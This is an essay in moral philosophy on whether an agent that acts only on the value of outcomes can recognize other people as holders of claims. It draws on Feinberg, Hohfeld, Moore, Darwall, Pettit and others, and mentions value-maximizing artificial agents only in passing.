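# Can an agent that recognizes only value-based reasons treat others as holders of claims?

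## What a claim is, and what an outcome-optimizer is

In moral philosophy, a claim is a person's entitlement to certain treatment from someone else, who wrongs that person by denying it. For example, a lender has a claim to repayment, and a patient has a claim that no surgeon operate without her consent. Many moral theories tell people to make things go as well as possible, and some say that is all there is to morality. On theories of this second kind, every reason for acting is value-based, meaning that it comes from how good the act's outcome would be. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with only value-based reasons could treat other people as holders of claims, or could at most treat them well. The dispute began as one about human morality, but it now also bears on artificial agents designed to maximize some measure of value.

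The best-known picture of good treatment without claims comes from Joel Feinberg's *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970). Feinberg asked readers to imagine Nowheresville, a world much like the actual one except that hardly anyone in it has rights. He made it as attractive as he could in other respects, with people at least as kind and compassionate as real people, and probably more so. They also have duties, but only ones that law or conscience requires, never ones that one person owes another. Drivers there stop at red lights because the law requires it. They owe this to the law and not to each other, so when two cars collide, neither driver has a grievance against the other, no matter who was at fault.

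Feinberg also allowed desert in a weak form. A master may find it fitting to reward a servant for splendid work, and the servant will be grateful for the reward, but has no grounds for complaint if none comes.

Promises, contracts and marriages look harder to admit, since they seem to create claims by their nature. Feinberg admitted them through what he called a sovereign right-monopoly, in which people make agreements with each other but owe every resulting obligation to God or a ruler. A husband who breaks his vows has wronged God, and his wife has no complaint of her own. Feinberg showed how strange this is with the example of a small boy whose father punishes him for kicking his brother. The boy will happily apologize to his father, whose affection he wants back, but he resists apologizing to his brother, because that would concede that his brother is someone he can wrong as well as harm,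 and to whom he must answer.

On Feinberg's account, Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. Its people may use force or trickery to get what they want, but none of them demands a thing as his due. Feinberg also suggested that human dignity may be nothing more than "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". This is easier to doubt, since Nowheresvillians can presumably still call each other cruel or careless, and a person who does so does not obviously lack self-respect. Even if Feinberg is wrong about dignity, his main observation holds, because anyone can say that a driver behaved badly, but only someone with a claim can say that the driver owed *her* better.

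### Claims and directed duties

The standard vocabulary comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, reserved the strict sense of the word for one of these relations, and he thought "claim" was the best synonym for it. If X has a right against Y that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty toward X to stay off, and the two statements are equivalent. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. Philosophers call such a duty a directed duty.

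A claim differs from a mere permission, which Hohfeld called a privilege. In his example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to keep out of his way. X therefore has permission to eat the salad and violates nobody's right if he does. But because he has no claim to it, an owner who holds on to the dish so tightly that X goes hungry violates no right of his.

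A claim also differs from a power, which is the ability to change what people may or must do. Someone who invites a neighbor into her house waives her claim that he stay out, which makes it permissible for him to enter. Consenting and promising are powers of the same type. Such powers come up often in arguments about claims because a person who holds a claim can usually waive it.

Feinberg thought that the bare equivalence of claim and duty left something out. If Nip has a claim against Tuck, then Tuck has a duty *because* something is due to Nip. Tuck is bound by that duty, while Nip is free to insist on it, complain if Tuck fails him, or release Tuck and forget the matter.

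Theorists still disagree about what gives a duty its direction. Will theorists hold that the claimant is the person with some control over the duty, and interest theorists hold that it is the person whose interests the duty protects. In *Rethinking Rights*, Pallikkathayil reviews a case that challenges the interest theory. Suppose you promise your brother that you will give your sister £100. Your brother has a claim that you do it, but theorists disagree about whether your sister has one. Your sister's daughter surely has none, although she will benefit because your sister will spend the money on her. So benefiting from a duty is not enough to make someone its claimant. Interest theorists respond by refining what they mean by "protects", and Pallikkathayil finds the counterexamples on both sides inconclusive. The argument here does not depend on which theory is right, since both camps agree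 that some duties are owed to a particular person.

If duties are owed to particular people, acting wrongly is distinct from wronging someone. In the opening pages of *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) compares three remarks: that it would be a bad thing if you did something, that you ought not do it, and that "I have a right that you not do" it. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road may do what he ought not do, but he wrongs nobody. A man who breaks Thomson's nose wrongs her. It follows not only that he should not do it, but also that she may defend herself against the attempt and that he ought to pay for the repair.

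Thomson attaches "other things being equal" to each of these consequences because she initially leaves open whether rights can give way. If they can, breaking a promise to prevent a disaster does not by itself show that an agent fails to recognize claims, since many people who take promises seriously would do the same. Defenders of claims also have to explain why violating a right wrongs its holder. According to *Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status*, two common assumptions make this hard to explain for violations in general, namely that claims always go with directed duties and that rights aim to protect the holder's interests.

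### The outcome-optimizer

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) is a classic statement of the opposite view of duty. In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore defined a person's duty as the action that will cause "more good to exist in the Universe than any possible alternative". An action is merely permissible if it will cause no less good than any alternative. Moore accepted what this implies for justice, arguing that the old maxim that justice must be done though the heavens fall can be right only if the universe gains more from the justice than it loses from the falling of the heavens.

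In an earlier chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore compared actions by the total value of each one "together with its consequences". This total includes the value of the act itself, so an action could be the best available purely because of what it is, even if nothing good came of it later. The objection that such an agent looks only at what happens afterwards is therefore mistaken.

The other is how much the agent can care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that Moore counted everyone's good equally and thought pleasure a minor good. The greatest goods were personal love and the appreciation of beauty. Moore also accepted a kind of desert, since he thought a wicked person's suffering could make the whole situation better although the suffering remained bad in itself. An agent acting on this theory might be tender, loyal and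 self-sacrificing, and would fit very well into Nowheresville.

Moore soon gave up the claim that this is what "duty" *means*. Bertrand Russell had pointed out that, on this definition, "one ought to do what will produce the most good" would mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore agreed, but kept the principle as a substantive truth that he took to be self-evident.

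An outcome-optimizer is an agent built on Moore's pattern, with the list of goods left open. It ranks possible states of the world and does whatever it expects to bring about the best one, and it has no other kind of reason for acting. Moore's duty depends on what an act *will* cause, but an agent has to go by what it expects. In the usual mathematical version, the agent assigns every possible state a number for its value. For each available act, it multiplies the value of each state by the probability of that state given the act and adds up the products. It then picks the act with the largest total. The values can depend on anything, including human happiness, the number of promises kept or the number of paperclips. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any such goal.

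The contrast with claims may seem to match the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this distinction with a telephone call. If the reason to call is that it would make *someone* happy, the reason is agent-neutral because it refers to nobody in particular. Calling a stranger would be just as good if it produced as much happiness. If the reason is that the call would make *the caller's own friend* happy, it is agent-relative, because a full statement of it must refer back to the person who has it.

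In Moore's theory, all reasons are agent-neutral. Claims seem to create agent-relative reasons, since Tuck's debt gives Tuck a reason to pay that a passer-by does not share. Darwall (2003) uses this point as part of his case against Moore in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*. He holds that reasons based on claims rest on authority between agents rather than on how the world should be.

The distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons does not exactly match the distinction between outcome-optimizers and other agents. An egoist who ranks states by his own welfare has agent-relative reasons, but he is as much an outcome-optimizer as Moore's impartial agent. Conversely, "this would be a violent assault" refers to no particular agent, so as a reason against acting it is formally agent-neutral. Yet someone could accept it as a reason not to commit assaults without taking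 it as a reason to reduce the number of assaults in the world. An outcome-optimizer is an agent whose reasons are all reasons to *bring something about*, whether or not they refer back to the agent. Making an optimizer's goals agent-relative does not by itself give it an understanding of claims.

### Conforming, believing and recognizing

The question "Could an outcome-optimizer treat people as holders of claims?" can mean three different things, so people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

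The question could be whether the agent can *conform* to claims, that is, do what they require for whatever reason. Obviously it can, at least some of the time. If paying Nip produces more good than keeping the money, an optimizer in Tuck's position will pay. How reliably the agent conforms depends on the circumstances and on what it values.

The question could also be whether the agent could *believe* that people have claims. Feinberg notes that if Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim *that* the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting for him, can lay claim *to* it. An optimizer could hold the bystander's belief, much as an atheist can know what a religion requires of its members. Moore's original definition made even this belief awkward. If "Tuck has a duty to pay Nip" means only that paying would do the most good, the words "to Nip" identify who gets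 the money, but not whom Tuck would wrong by keeping it. Moore later dropped the definition, which removed this obstacle.

The question could also be whether the agent can *recognize* the claim, taking Nip's authority to demand the money as itself a reason to pay. Most of the philosophical dispute is about recognition. Pallikkathayil gives an example that shows how different it is from kindness. Suppose a surgeon could save five people by taking the organs of a sixth, and suppose the surgeon is a crude consequentialist, who asks only whether doing so would produce the most happiness. The sixth person's opinion counts only so far as it affects his happiness, and through that the total. Someone who accepts a duty to leave the man's body to him would instead treat his opinion as a limit on what the surgeon may do. Pallikkathayil adds that the man would still be at the surgeon's disposal even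 if the surgeon's aim were to do whatever is best for him.

But she limits the charge to a *crude* consequentialist. If the aim of producing the most happiness could itself justify a duty to leave people in control of their own bodies, the man's refusal would constrain the surgeon after all. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether an outcome-optimizer can derive that duty from its aim and still be an outcome-optimizer.

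Recognition concerns an agent's reasons, and those are harder to observe than its conduct. Four questions give the issue something definite to turn on:

- **Does consent permit?** When a homeowner invites a neighbor in, her word makes his entry permissible. An agent might instead treat the invitation as evidence that a visit would please her.
- **Does refusal settle the matter?** The man on the operating table says no. Either his answer closes the question of taking his organs, or it goes into the balance with everything else.
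- **Does a breach call for an apology?** Regret that the world is worse than it might have been can be addressed to anybody, as the boy's apology was to his father. An apology for a breach has to go to the person wronged.
- **Can the other person hold the agent to account?** In Nowheresville the injured driver can at most report the offender to the authorities. If she has a claim, the offender must answer to her, and it is up to her whether to press the complaint or let it go.

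## The argument that an outcome-optimizer cannot recognize claims

Most of the argument that an outcome-optimizer could not recognize claims comes from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who developed it in several papers and in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He usually introduces it with the example of a painful foot.

### Two reasons to move a foot

Suppose someone has stepped on your foot and is still standing there. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving him a reason to get off. The first is to get him to see that you are in pain and to want you to be free of it. He would then regard your pain as a bad state of the world and see some reason to end it. This reason is agent-neutral, since it would hold for anyone who could end the pain, and it holds for him because he is so well placed to do it. You might not even have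 to speak to him, since a grimace or a whimper would be enough if he noticed it.

Or you could demand that he move. He can sensibly accept the reason this gives him only if he accepts your authority to make the demand. If he does, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal, because one person addresses it to another and because it would not exist if nobody had the authority to address it. The badness of your pain would still be a reason even if no one could demand anything.

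You can demand that someone get off your foot as the person whose foot it is, or as a member of a moral community whose members expect one another to stay off people's feet. Darwall, in *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, distinguishes these two forms of accountability with the example of a promise. Someone who breaks a promise does wrong, and she answers to everyone for that. She also wrongs the person she promised, and she answers to that person personally. Only this personal accountability corresponds to a claim. But an outcome-optimizer would have trouble with both forms, because each depends on somebody's authority to demand the act.

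In ordinary life, your pain when a man stands on your foot and your demand that he get off favor the same act. They would favor different acts if his standing there somehow reduced how many feet people stepped on elsewhere. Schaab (2022) points out in *Moral Obligation* that reasoning from outcomes would then favor staying put, whereas an obligation to get off would still require this particular man to get off. Darwall uses a parallel case, in which interfering with one person's choices would prevent someone else's interference.

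An agent-relative reason need not involve anyone's claim, as the egoist's case already showed. Darwall gives another example, a man who carefully follows a norm of never stepping on people's feet. He may treat the norm as his weightiest reason, or even as an exclusionary reason, which is Joseph Raz's term for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. But he denies that anyone, even God, has the authority to demand that he follow it. Like the inhabitants of Feinberg's Nowheresville, he does not think others have a right to his care. If he steps on your foot, he will think that he has broken his rule, but not that he has wronged you.

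### Why value alone does not yield authority

Darwall defines a second-personal reason together with three other notions, each of which refers to the rest:

- **Practical authority.** A has authority over B if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying.
- **Valid demand.** A demand is valid if A has the authority to make it of B, who thereby has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to A for doing so.
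- **Second-personal reason.** B has such a reason if it comes from a valid demand of someone with authority over B, to whom B is accountable for complying.
- **Accountability.** B is accountable to A if A has the authority to make some valid demand of B.

The definitions are openly circular. Darwall infers that premises containing none of the defined notions cannot entail a conclusion that contains one. He writes in his book, as quoted by Schaab, that there is "no way to break into this circle from outside it". In particular, facts about how good it would be for your foot to be free cannot entail that you have the standing to demand it.

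But the circle alone does not prove this. "Buyer", "seller", "sale" and "price" also imply one another, and anyone who understands ownership and exchange can explain all four. Darwall therefore needs a separate reason to think that the concepts in the circle cannot be explained in terms of value.

Darwall argues that even a strict requirement can exist without anyone having the authority to demand compliance, and he uses logic as an example. Reason requires people not to believe things that contradict the consequences of what they know, but strangers have no standing to demand that they be consistent. Others gain that standing only in special contexts, such as when two people have agreed to work out a problem together.

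Another argument comes from a disagreement that Darwall describes in *What Are Moral Reasons?* (2017). Two people agree that moral reasons most favor the act that would produce the most good. One thinks that omitting it is always wrong, while the other thinks that a person may refuse if the act would require a large enough sacrifice from her. Neither is confused about what the words mean, so the concept of an obligation must differ from the concept of what moral reasons most favor. Darwall locates the difference in accountability, because the two are arguing about whether someone who refuses without an excuse deserves blame.

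Moore had used the same style of argument to show that "good" does not mean "pleasant", since anyone can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. The argument shows that two concepts differ, but a familiar objection is that different concepts can refer to the same thing, as people discovered with water and H₂O. So authority might turn out to consist in some fact about value, even though nobody could discover this by thinking about the word.

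Raz's account of authority looks like a reduction of this sort, and *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics* (Stern 2014) summarizes his dispute with Darwall over it. According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", someone has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons you already have by accepting their directions than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Darwall replies with the example of an expert in Chinese cooking. You will make a better dinner if you do whatever the expert tells you, so he meets Raz's condition. He still has no authority over you, because he cannot insist that you obey. You only have a reason to treat him *as if* he had authority.

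This reply is convincing, partly because the same mistake is easy to spot with beliefs. The comfort of believing that your lost dog is alive is no evidence that it is. Likewise, the advantages of treating someone as an authority do not make her one. But the cook example defeats only the simple form of Raz's condition. A more demanding condition might do better, and other reductions work differently. On David Enoch's account, for example, a demand triggers a reason that the hearer already had.

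Darwall thinks utilitarians can still defend their theory, but they have to argue for it from assumptions about what people can demand of each other. They might say that everyone has an equal claim to have their preferences count. Someone who maximized preference satisfaction for that reason would often act exactly as an outcome-optimizer would, but would not be one, because they would be maximizing out of respect for people's authority.

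### Do claims come before demands?

Some philosophers who share Darwall's suspicion of outcomes, including R. Jay Wallace and Ariel Zylberman, think he has the order of explanation backwards. Their objection, which Schaab discusses, is that people are obligated not to enslave others whether or not anyone demands that they comply. A demand for freedom seems justified because people already have a claim to freedom, so the claim cannot come from the demand.

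Schaab replies that on Darwall's view an obligation depends on what people can *legitimately* demand, not on what they happen to demand. This deals with the case of slavery, but it raises the question of what makes a demand legitimate, if not the claim it expresses. Schaab answers that the practice of making demands has its own standards, much as a game has rules, and that these standards determine which demands are legitimate without relying on prior moral facts. Darwall's own answer, as Stern reports it, starts from Wallace's concession that the victim of a wrong has a privileged basis for complaint. Darwall argues that such a complaint involves blame, and that blame already implies the authority to demand better treatment.

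Stern also describes the related worry that, if treading on your foot violates your right, your entitlement to object may not give the offender any *further* reason to move. Perhaps the right already supplies the whole reason. Darwall responds that ignoring a legitimate demand is disrespectful, and that an account which mentions only the right leaves this out. That seems correct when the offender hears you shout and stays put, but it is less clear that your entitlement to object adds anything when he has trodden on your foot unawares and you have not yet objected.

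An outcome-optimizer gains little from this dispute, whichever side is right. Wallace and Zylberman treat claims as basic, but they agree with Darwall that reasons based on outcomes do not amount to obligations. If they are right, the optimizer fails because it does not respond to the claim itself, and its failure to respond to demands is a result of this.

### The comparison with belief

So far the argument has been about what claims are. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) adds an argument about what agents can do, based on a contrast between demands and testimony.

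Suppose a friend tells you that a bridge is closed. This gives you a reason to believe it, but only because her telling you is evidence. Darwall allows that being told something directly may give you a reason that overhearing it would not, because of the trust between you and the speaker. Even so, if you have no grounds for thinking your friend's beliefs are reliable, nothing she tells you gives you a reason to believe it. And if you are standing on the bridge watching traffic cross, her saying that it is closed gives you no reason to believe that it is.

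A demand can give someone a reason to act without being evidence that the act would do good. Suppose Nip, who is rich and careless, demands the money that Tuck owes him, and both know that it would do more good if Tuck kept it. Nip's demand does not reveal a hidden benefit in paying, but if it is valid, Tuck still has a reason to pay. Similarly, Darwall argues that soldiers whose sergeant orders them to fall in do not assume that she has noticed some special value in their standing in a line.

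Advice is like testimony in this respect, although it concerns what to do. When a doctor advises you to take your medicine, she points out that it will do you good, which would be a reason to take it even if she said nothing. Darwall therefore treats advice as a claim on your beliefs about your reasons, whereas a demand is a claim on your conduct. One person can address testimony to another, but its force ultimately depends on facts that are independent of both. He concludes that no reasons for belief are "second-personal all the way down", while the reasons that demands create are.

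With this contrast in place, his argument against Moore goes as follows:

1. On Moore's picture, deciding what to do means finding the act with the best outcome.
2. Reasoning of this sort answers to a ranking of outcomes as belief answers to the facts. Nobody can reason her way to a belief on the ground that it would be desirable to hold it. Darwall calls this "psychically impossible". If Moore's picture were true, it would be equally impossible to decide to do something for any reason other than the value of outcomes.
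3. But whoever addresses a demand to someone presupposes that the hearer can act on it simply by accepting the speaker's authority. The reason this authority gives him does not reduce to the value of any outcome.
4. A hearer who considers whether the demand is valid presupposes the same thing about himself.
5. People who make and consider demands therefore take themselves to have a freedom that Moore's picture leaves no room for.
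6. So, as participants in this practice, they cannot accept Moore's picture of how they decide what to do.

Darwall argues against Moore's picture as a theory about human beings. That picture is true of an outcome-optimizer by definition, so the argument instead implies that the optimizer lacks the freedom that demands presuppose. If you tell it to get off your foot, it can treat your words only as it would treat a whimper, as evidence of how much the foot hurts. It may also consider that you will be angry if it ignores you. But if it already knew about the pain, and your anger did not matter to the outcome, your demand would give it no reason to move.

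The comparison in step 2 concerns reasoning. People do believe what comforts them, and they do things they think are for the worst, but Darwall claims that they cannot reason their way there, taking the comfort as grounds for the belief. This limit comes from the nature of belief, which aims at truth, unlike an assumption made for the sake of argument. Darwall thinks that action has no such built-in aim. A person can know that an act would make the world better than any alternative would and still sensibly ask whether she has reason to do something else, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether the truth has any bearing on what to believe.

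If Darwall is right, an outcome-optimizer is confined to outcomes because of the kind of agent it is, not because acting for reasons requires it. Darwall concedes that Moore's picture fits fairly well how things look to someone who simply has desires. To a hungry person, it seems that the world would be better if she were fed, and that deciding what to do is a matter of bringing that about. On his account, she stops seeing things this way when she makes a demand of someone or someone makes one of her.

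Step 4 is easier to resist. In the 2006 paper, Darwall writes that merely considering a claim acknowledges the speaker's authority to present it. But a newspaper editor may read a crank's letter in case it contains a story, without thinking that its writer has any standing to be heard. An optimizer would listen to demands in the same way. In his earlier paper, Darwall restricts the point to hearers who consider a claim "second personally". This restricted version is plausible, but it does not apply to an agent that never considers claims that way.

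### Could outcome-optimizers give each other orders?

Christine Korsgaard, a leading defender of Kant's ethics, offers an apparent counterexample in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007). She imagines a commander and a soldier who both think that reasons come from the value of states of the world. They believe that inferiors have a reason of this kind to obey superiors, and that rank therefore warrants command, submission and accountability. The commander gives orders, the soldier obeys, and both accept that he must answer to her if he does not. They seem to have everything that making and answering demands involves, while still holding Moore's view of reasons.

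Whether they have it depends on what the soldier does when an order leads to a worse outcome. Suppose he obeys because obedience is a good thing for the world to contain. He will then disobey whenever disobeying would produce enough obedience elsewhere, and the commander's "authority" is just a generally useful arrangement. If instead he obeys because she outranks him, whatever the effect on the total, he is acting on her authority, and Moore's picture no longer describes him. So the example does not show that outcome-based reasons can replace second-personal ones.

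Korsgaard discusses cases like the commander's to question Darwall's argument. Darwall hopes to show that anyone who addresses a demand must regard the hearer as an equal, and she doubts that such cases can establish this. She is not defending Moore. She doubts that reasons based purely on states of the world are coherent, because their authority over the mind would not come from the mind itself.

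Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, questions whether there is a distinctively second-personal way of reasoning. To blame someone fairly, people must assume that she could have worked out what she ought to do, but it does not follow that she had to do so by some special process of exchanging demands. A person deciding alone can take other people's legitimate claims into account, and Pauer-Studer adds that moral thinking cannot consist only of real conversations about them. This is a fair criticism of how Darwall describes moral reasoning, but it does little to help the optimizer. Whether it reasons alone or with others, the optimizer cannot count the fact that someone has a claim as a reason in its own right.

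### What if the presupposition is false?

Step 3 is a claim about what people presuppose when they make demands, and presuppositions can be false. A plaintiff who argues her case presupposes that the judge will decide it on the law. If the defendant has bribed him, she is wrong, though her argument still makes sense. Similarly, the practice of making demands shows what capacities and authority people assume they have, but not that they actually have them. Darwall grants in a footnote that any particular assumption of authority might be mistaken. He refers the reader to his book, where he argues that anyone who takes up the perspective from which people make demands is committed to the equal authority of everyone who can take it up.

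A demand presupposes that the hearer can act on the speaker's authority, which an outcome-optimizer cannot do. Darwall holds that you can intelligibly hold someone responsible only if he could hold himself responsible, by recognizing the authority behind the demand and complying for that reason. He contrasts this with reasons of prudence. Medicine that is good for a patient gives her a reason to take it, even if nobody could ever get her to see this, whereas second-personal reasons apply only to those whom one can reasonably expect to accept them. The awkward consequence is that second-personal reasons do not apply to an outcome-optimizer at all. If it stood on your foot, it would hurt you and you would have excellent reasons to push it off, but it would not be violating an obligation.

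Many people will find this hard to accept. Pallikkathayil's surgeon, who would take one man's organs to save five others, seems to wrong the man even if the surgeon can see him only as a source of happiness and organs. Anyone sure that the surgeon wrongs him has to give up part of Darwall's account, perhaps by agreeing with Wallace that the man's claim doesn't depend on anyone's ability to respond to a demand.

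Another of Korsgaard's objections concerns a person who never holds himself or anyone else responsible and never resents anything. Darwall concedes that avoiding demands altogether is coherent, although he thinks it would be psychologically very difficult. He says that such a person would fail to appreciate reasons that the rest of us can see. Korsgaard asks whether the person has these reasons, or would have had them only if he had joined in the practice. Darwall can answer that a human being who has the capacity to hold people responsible but neglects it does have these reasons and fails to see them. An outcome-optimizer lacks that capacity, so by Darwall's own standard it has no such reasons to miss.

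### Understanding claims from outside

Darwall's argument does not support the stronger conclusion that an outcome-optimizer could not even *understand* claims, and he gives some evidence against it. Hobbes's "fool" says that there is no such thing as justice, and Hume's "sensible knave" is generally honest but cheats when it is safe and profitable. Darwall thinks skeptics like these can accept his whole analysis of moral obligation. They can agree that morality purports to create second-personal reasons but deny that those reasons are genuine.

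An outcome-optimizer could know about claims in the way an anthropologist knows about a taboo. Suppose she lives among people who forbid anyone to speak the name of a dead chief. She can learn who takes offense when someone says it, what the offender must do to make peace, and which relatives may excuse him. She may keep the taboo more carefully than the locals do, because she does not want to upset anyone or lose their cooperation. But she does not treat the family's authority to forbid the name as a reason for silence. Similarly, the more an outcome-optimizer knew about claims, the better it could conform to them when doing so served its ends.

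The comparison may make the optimizer seem more capable than it is, since the anthropologist can model foreign obligations on those at home. An agent that had never acted on anybody's authority would have no such model. Darwall also describes this authority as one that "we can recognize only from a second-person standpoint". But recognizing authority in his sense involves accepting it, which is not necessary for describing it accurately. People born blind can learn which things are red and what follows from their being red, and can use the word correctly even if there is something about red that they do not grasp.

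A subtler difficulty is whether the optimizer could believe that a claim binds it. By Darwall's definitions, a valid demand gives its recipient a reason to comply. The anthropologist avoids this consequence by thinking that the taboo does not bind her. If an optimizer believed that your demand to get off your foot was valid, it would have to believe that it had a reason to move that it could not act on. It could avoid this by regarding all claims as the anthropologist regards the taboo, as rules that people enforce on each other but that give nobody a genuine reason to comply. Or it could accept that claims are binding among people who can respond to them, but believe that it is not part of that group. It could then sincerely believe that Tuck owes Nip the money, but not that it could ever owe Nip anything itself.

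## The reply that respecting rights produces the best outcomes

Darwall's optimizer works out the value of each act before acting. Many utilitarians, who hold that people should produce as much well-being as possible, would reply that a wiser optimizer would notice that people's lives go better when others respect their rights, and would train itself to respect those rights without working anything out. Its daily conduct might be hard to tell from that of someone who recognizes claims. Philosophers call this strategy indirect, because the value of outcomes justifies a rule, a habit or an institution, which then guides the act.

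### Rights as rules that do good

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He accepted that people have claims, and wrote that injustice differs from other wrongdoing because some particular person can demand the just act as his right. To have a right, on his account, is to have something that society ought to protect one in possessing. If an objector asks why it ought to, Mill answers, "I can give him no other reason than general utility." By this he mainly meant security. People can do without most goods, but without security they cannot count on keeping anything beyond the present moment. Mill thought this was why rights seem absolute, even though they rest on utility like every other consideration.

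R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) separates the rule from its justification more sharply. At the intuitive level, people apply simple learned principles, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they choose these principles by asking which ones would do the most good if people accepted them, and they settle conflicts between principles. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would think only at the critical level, and a "prole" who could think only at the intuitive one. Real people fall in between. For Hare, rights have their main use at the intuitive level, where a well-brought-up person does not ask whether a particular right is worth respecting in the case at hand.

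A consequentialist judges acts by the value of their outcomes, whether or not well-being is the only value. Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist", from *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), is committed to a life that does the most good, but has no fixed method of deciding how to act. She acts from love or loyalty when that would do more good than calculating. She would still try to live differently if she came to think that her way of life was not morally defensible.

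L. W. Sumner applied the strategy to institutions in *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987). As David Copp explains in *Consequentialist Rights* (1989), Sumner holds that a moral right is a conventional right that a society is morally justified in conferring, and that the overall good justifies conferring it. Saying that people have a moral right to worship freely is therefore equivalent to saying that a policy of giving them the conventional right is justified. Sumner accepts the consequence that the moral right cannot be the reason for the policy.

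Against Sumner, Copp imagines an evil genius who threatens to kill the whole population if any society's rules give people a right to worship freely. It would then arguably be best if no society's rules did. Yet someone can say without contradiction that people would still have a moral right to worship freely, and that the threat merely prevents societies from acknowledging it. This refutes Sumner's claim that saying people have a moral right is logically equivalent to saying it would be best for a society's rules to give them that right. It does not prove that the right would exist, since a consequentialist can reply that people would only have excellent reasons to wish they could have it.

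The indirect approach still has defenders. Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, includes moral rights in a theory that partly resembles rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if the best set of rules permits it.

### Goods that disappear under calculation

If rules were only a remedy for poor judgment, an agent with good judgment could do without them. In *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986), Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan offered a further reason for not calculating. Their restrictive consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes but limits how much she thinks about outcomes when deciding what to do, partly because some goods are "calculatively elusive", meaning that an agent who calculates how to produce them will fail. Spontaneity is an obvious example. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, quoted in Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*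 (2024), gave another when he denied that any orthodox utilitarian ever thought "the lover should kiss his mistress with an eye to a common weal".

Pettit had applied this idea to rights in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988). The usual objection was that a consequentialist could only treat respect for rights as a goal, to be balanced against other goals, whereas to recognize someone's right is to accept a limit on how one pursues any goal. Pettit's reply was that people gain something from others' accepting such limits which they cannot get in any other way. In outline, the argument goes like this:

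1. It is good for a person to be secure against interference in certain matters, and not just to escape interference.
2. She is secure against a particular agent only if he would not interfere whenever interfering seemed best to him.
3. An agent who decides each case by its outcome would interfere whenever that seemed best.
4. So he cannot give her this security, however rarely he interferes.
5. An agent who wants people to have it therefore has reason to stop deciding such cases by their outcomes.

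This goes further than Hare, because it applies even to an archangel, who calculates perfectly. A person who knew that the archangel would leave her alone only while its calculations favored doing so would still be vulnerable to a change in the result.

In the 2024 paper Pettit makes the same point about friendship. Suppose a friend asks you to help her move. If you first have to calculate whether helping would promote the general good, or even the general good of friendship, you may still carry the boxes, but you do not give her friendship, even if she never finds out about the calculation. Similarly, you give people respect only if you act on the fact that they are independent persons, rather than on the benefits of treating them that way. To promote some values, an agent must therefore, "paradoxically", deliberate about something other than those values.

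An agent who never thought about outcomes would sometimes do terrible things out of loyalty. Pettit's solution is for the agent to let friendship or respect guide her until a "red flag" goes up, such as a friend asking for help moving a body, and then to deliberate about consequences again. Bernard Williams had complained that someone who keeps looking out for exceptions has "one thought too many" to be a proper friend. Pettit answers that she need not check for red flags each time, as long as she would notice one. This seems right, because ordinary friends would also refuse to help hide a body, and we don't think less of their friendship for it.

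But Pettit says that the flag goes up when following the disposition seems likely to jeopardize the good overall, and the surgeon who could save five people with one man's organs appears to face such a case. Pettit calls cases like this perhaps the toughest challenge for his view, and he gives several reasons why it might not require the killing. Killing the man might demoralize the surgeon, or weaken a valuable norm from which he had exempted himself. The outcomes might be too different to rank. Even if killing were best, it might be so hard on the surgeon that nobody could blame him for refusing. Any of these reasons may be true, but none of them is that the patient has not agreed.

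### Mary's driveway

The stakes in organ theft are so high that both sides can appeal to disastrous consequences. David Lyons, in *Utility and Rights* (1982), chose a case with very low stakes. Mary rents a house with a garage, and she alone may use its driveway, but she sometimes finds someone else's car there. Mintoff, in *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?*, describes a neighbor who comes home late one night and faces a long, cold walk from the nearest legal parking space. He will move his car from Mary's driveway early in the morning, and he reasons soundly that this is unlikely to inconvenience her.

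Lyons assumes that the law is right to give Mary the driveway and asks whether her legal right has moral force. By this he means that it creates a threshold, so that some considerations that would otherwise justify parking there no longer do. The threshold has a limit, so an ambulance driver on an urgent call may block the driveway even if Mary refuses permission.

Suppose that parking there saves the neighbor 5 units of welfare and that the expected loss to everyone else, including Mary, is 3. An outcome-optimizer parks whenever the gain exceeds the loss, so it would park here. If Mary's right has moral force, the gain must exceed the loss by more than some positive amount, say 50. The ambulance meets this threshold, but the neighbor doesn't. A utilitarian can reply that the neighbor may oversleep or get into the habit of parking there, which raises the expected loss to perhaps 6. But the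 utilitarian's threshold is still zero, because any gain larger than the loss would justify parking.

Lyons argues that utilitarians cannot supply a positive threshold. They judge both institutions and acts by how much these promote welfare, yet the best institutions will sometimes permit or require acts that are not the best. Mintoff gives two reasons why this is bound to happen. Lawmakers cannot practically consider every circumstance, so the rules will fit some cases badly. And rewards and punishments work only if they depend on what people did, so an official must sometimes impose a penalty that does no good in that instance. So utilitarians can justify the law that gives Mary her driveway, but not everything that people do in obedience to it.

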